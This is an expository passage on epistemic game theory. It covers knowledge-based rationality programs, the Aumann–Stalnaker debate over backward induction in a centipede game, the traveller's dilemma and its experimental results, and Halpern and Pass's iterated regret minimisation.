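In their earlier paper on games, Halpern and Moses express rationality as a knowledge-based program. For each strategy S, it has the following instruction:

A player should play strategy S if they believe that they are about to play it and that no other strategy would give them a higher expected payoff.

The second part of the test is a counterfactual, since the player is not going to play another strategy. To evaluate it, one considers the world in which this player switches and everyone else plays as before. The system must therefore include such worlds, even if their probability is 0.

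Suppose each player's initial local state contains a strategy, and the protocol is to play it. This protocol implements the program if the strategy passes the test in every local state that has positive probability. As before, the players then play rationalizable strategies if their priors differ, a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior, and a Nash equilibrium if that prior also makes their choices independent.

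A second version of the program tests moves instead of whole strategies. It yields sequential equilibrium if information sets correctly describe what players know and a common prior makes strategies independent and gives every possibility at least an infinitesimal probability. When information sets don't correctly describe what players know, the program still covers the forgetful player who has to guess nature's move, and it distinguishes the plan worth 3 from the plan worth 3.5. If "expect no more" refers to the worst possible payoff instead of the average, the program describes another kind of equilibrium.

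This shows what the various equilibria have in common, but it is of limited help in choosing a strategy. The program checks a plan that the player already has. In a game with several equilibria, it has several implementations and gives no basis for choosing among them.

### The dispute over backward induction

If players can see all earlier moves, they can solve a finite game by backward induction, working out the best last move first, then the best move before it, and so on back to the beginning. Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to this solution. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the theorem in terms of partitions and assumes that each player knows their own strategy. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that Aumann's conclusion does not follow. The 1998 TARK conference held a two-and-a-half-hour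 round table on the question, as Halpern recalls in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2003).

Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, set out Halpern's analysis with a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass:

1. Alice can stop, which gives both players 2, or pass.
2. Bob can then stop, which gives both 1, or pass.
3. Alice can then stop, which gives both 0, or pass, which gives both 3.

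By backward induction Alice would pass at the end, so Bob should pass, and so should Alice at the start. Both get 3. Now consider a model with the following worlds (a fifth plays no part in the argument):

| World | Alice's first move | Bob's move, if he gets one | Alice's last move, if she gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Stop | Stop | Pass |
| w₂ | Pass | Stop | Pass |
| w₃ | Pass | Stop | Stop |
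| w₄ | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Bob cannot tell w₂ from w₃, but otherwise both players know which world they are in. The actual world is w₁, where Alice stops at once and both get 2. A player counts as irrational at a position only if they know that another strategy would earn them more from there on.

Alice is rational at the start because she knows that Bob would stop and leave her with 1. The dispute is about the rationality of Bob, who never moves but plans to stop if he gets a turn.

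By Aumann's definition, Bob's plan is irrational. In w₁ he knows that Alice would pass at the end, so he knows that passing would earn him 3 and stopping only 1. Rationality is therefore not common knowledge in w₁, so the theorem does not apply.

Stalnaker instead asks what Bob would believe if Alice actually passed. In the model, the closest world where she passes is w₂. There Bob cannot rule out w₃, where Alice would stop at the end and he would get 0, so he can rationally stop and take 1. The closest world where Alice gets a last move is w₄, and there she rationally passes. So in w₁ both players would be rational at every position. This is common knowledge, since neither considers any world other than w₁ possible, yet they do not follow backward induction.

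Halpern showed that both theorems are correct and that they differ in how players revise their beliefs. Before the game, Bob is certain that Alice would pass at the end, but after her surprising first move he no longer is. Under Halpern's additional condition, this cannot happen, because a surprise never makes a player consider possible a way of playing the rest of the game that they had previously ruled out. Bob would then still expect Alice to pass at the end, so he would have to pass, and Alice, who knows this, would pass at the start. Repeating this argument from the last move to the first proves Aumann's conclusion for every game in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff.

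Halpern's condition is less plausible when the first player should stop at once by backward induction. In another of Pacuit and Roy's examples, the payoffs for Alice and Bob are (2, 1) if Alice stops at once, (1, 6) if Bob stops, and either (7, 5) or (6, 6), as Alice chooses, if neither stops. Alice would choose 7 at the end, so Bob would stop to get 6 rather than 5, and Alice should therefore stop at once to get 2 rather than 1. If Bob does have to move, either Alice has made a mistake or she doubts his rationality or his beliefs. In both cases, rationality was not common knowledge. Halpern's condition still requires Bob to trust Alice to play well at the end.

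*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* reports that some theorists have concluded that common knowledge of rationality is inconsistent in such games, and others that the standard models are incomplete. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi offered an alternative in 2002. One player strongly believes that another is rational if the first player keeps this belief as long as it is consistent with the moves seen so far. If the players are rational and there is common strong belief in their rationality, the game ends as backward induction predicts. Pacuit and Roy call this the dominant view. Its advantage is that it makes explicit what players will think after a surprise.

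### The traveller's dilemma

Common knowledge of rationality can also lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would act on. In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical suitcases. Each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both in full. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim, m, gets m + 2, and the other gets m − 2.

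Suppose h is the highest claim that the owners have not yet ruled out, and h is above 2. Whatever Alice believes about Bob, h is not a best response:

- If she thinks Bob might claim h, she should claim h − 1 instead. This earns h + 1 rather than h if he claims h, and h − 1 rather than h − 3 if he claims h − 1. If he claims less, it makes no difference.
- If the highest claim she expects from Bob is some lower number m, she should claim m instead of h. This earns m rather than m − 2 if he claims m, and otherwise makes no difference.

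Rational owners therefore never claim 100. If they know that both are rational, they never claim 99 either, and each further level of mutual knowledge removes another number. After 97 levels only 2 is left, and both owners claiming 2 is also the only Nash equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, describe an experiment in which Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit a strategy. Of the 51 who did, 45 named a single number, and of those, 33 chose 95 or more and only 3 chose 2. When the experimenters matched every entry against all the others, 97 earned the most, with an average of $85.09, and 2 earned the least, with $3.92.

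These players presumably understood the argument for 2 better than anyone. A high claim is sensible if one expects others to claim a lot, so their choices do not show that they were irrational. The results are evidence against the assumption that players reason from 97 levels of knowledge about each other's rationality.

Capra and colleagues (1999) varied the size of the reward and penalty, which is 2 in the version above. When it was small, people made high claims and kept making them as they repeated the game. When it was large, they started much lower and converged on the lowest claim within a few rounds. The standard argument cannot explain the difference, since it leads to the lowest claim for every penalty above 1.

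### Minimising regret

Halpern and Pass propose a different rule for players who do not know what others will do. The regret of a claim is how much less it earns than the best claim would have earned. A player chooses a claim whose highest possible regret is lowest.

With a penalty of 2, every claim from 96 to 100 has a maximum regret of 3. For example, if Alice claims 100 and Bob claims 99, she gets 97, but claiming 98 would have earned her 100. Lower claims have a higher maximum regret. If she claims 95 and Bob claims 100, she gets 97, but claiming 99 would have earned her 101.

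The players then repeat the calculation with only the five remaining claims:

| Alice's claim | Regret if Bob claims 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only the claim of 97 survives, which is also the claim that did best among the game theorists. For a penalty p below 50, the method gives 101 − 2p, which is 81 for a penalty of 10 and 21 for a penalty of 40. For penalties of 50 or more, it gives 2. This agrees with the pattern Capra and colleagues found.

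The result cannot depend on common knowledge of what the players will do, because if Alice knew that Bob would claim 97, she should claim 96. Halpern and Pass therefore give higher levels of rationality less weight instead of treating them all as certain. Alice gives the most weight to the possibility that Bob might claim anything. To choose among the claims this leaves, she considers the far less likely case that he minimises regret, then the still less likely case that he also expects her to minimise regret, and so on.

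The second round makes the debatable assumption that players feel no regret about claims they have already discarded. If they did, 97 would be no better than the other remaining claims. For example, if Alice claimed 97 and Bob claimed 96, she would get 94, but claiming 95 would have earned her 97, so her regret would be 3.

The method does have some support from other games. In one that Goeree and Holt (2001) tested, the first player wants to match the second, who wants to avoid a match:

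| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| First player chooses b | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses strategy a with probability 1/2. In the experiment, first players chose it 96 per cent of the time, and second players chose b 86 per cent of the time. Iterated regret minimisation predicts that the first player chooses a and the second chooses b.

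Halpern and Pass knew of these experiments when they proposed their method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The method fits people's behaviour less well in the centipede game. In experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), the payoffs doubled with every pass, and people usually passed for a while but rarely until the end. With payoffs that grow this fast, players who minimise regret would keep passing until the last possible move.
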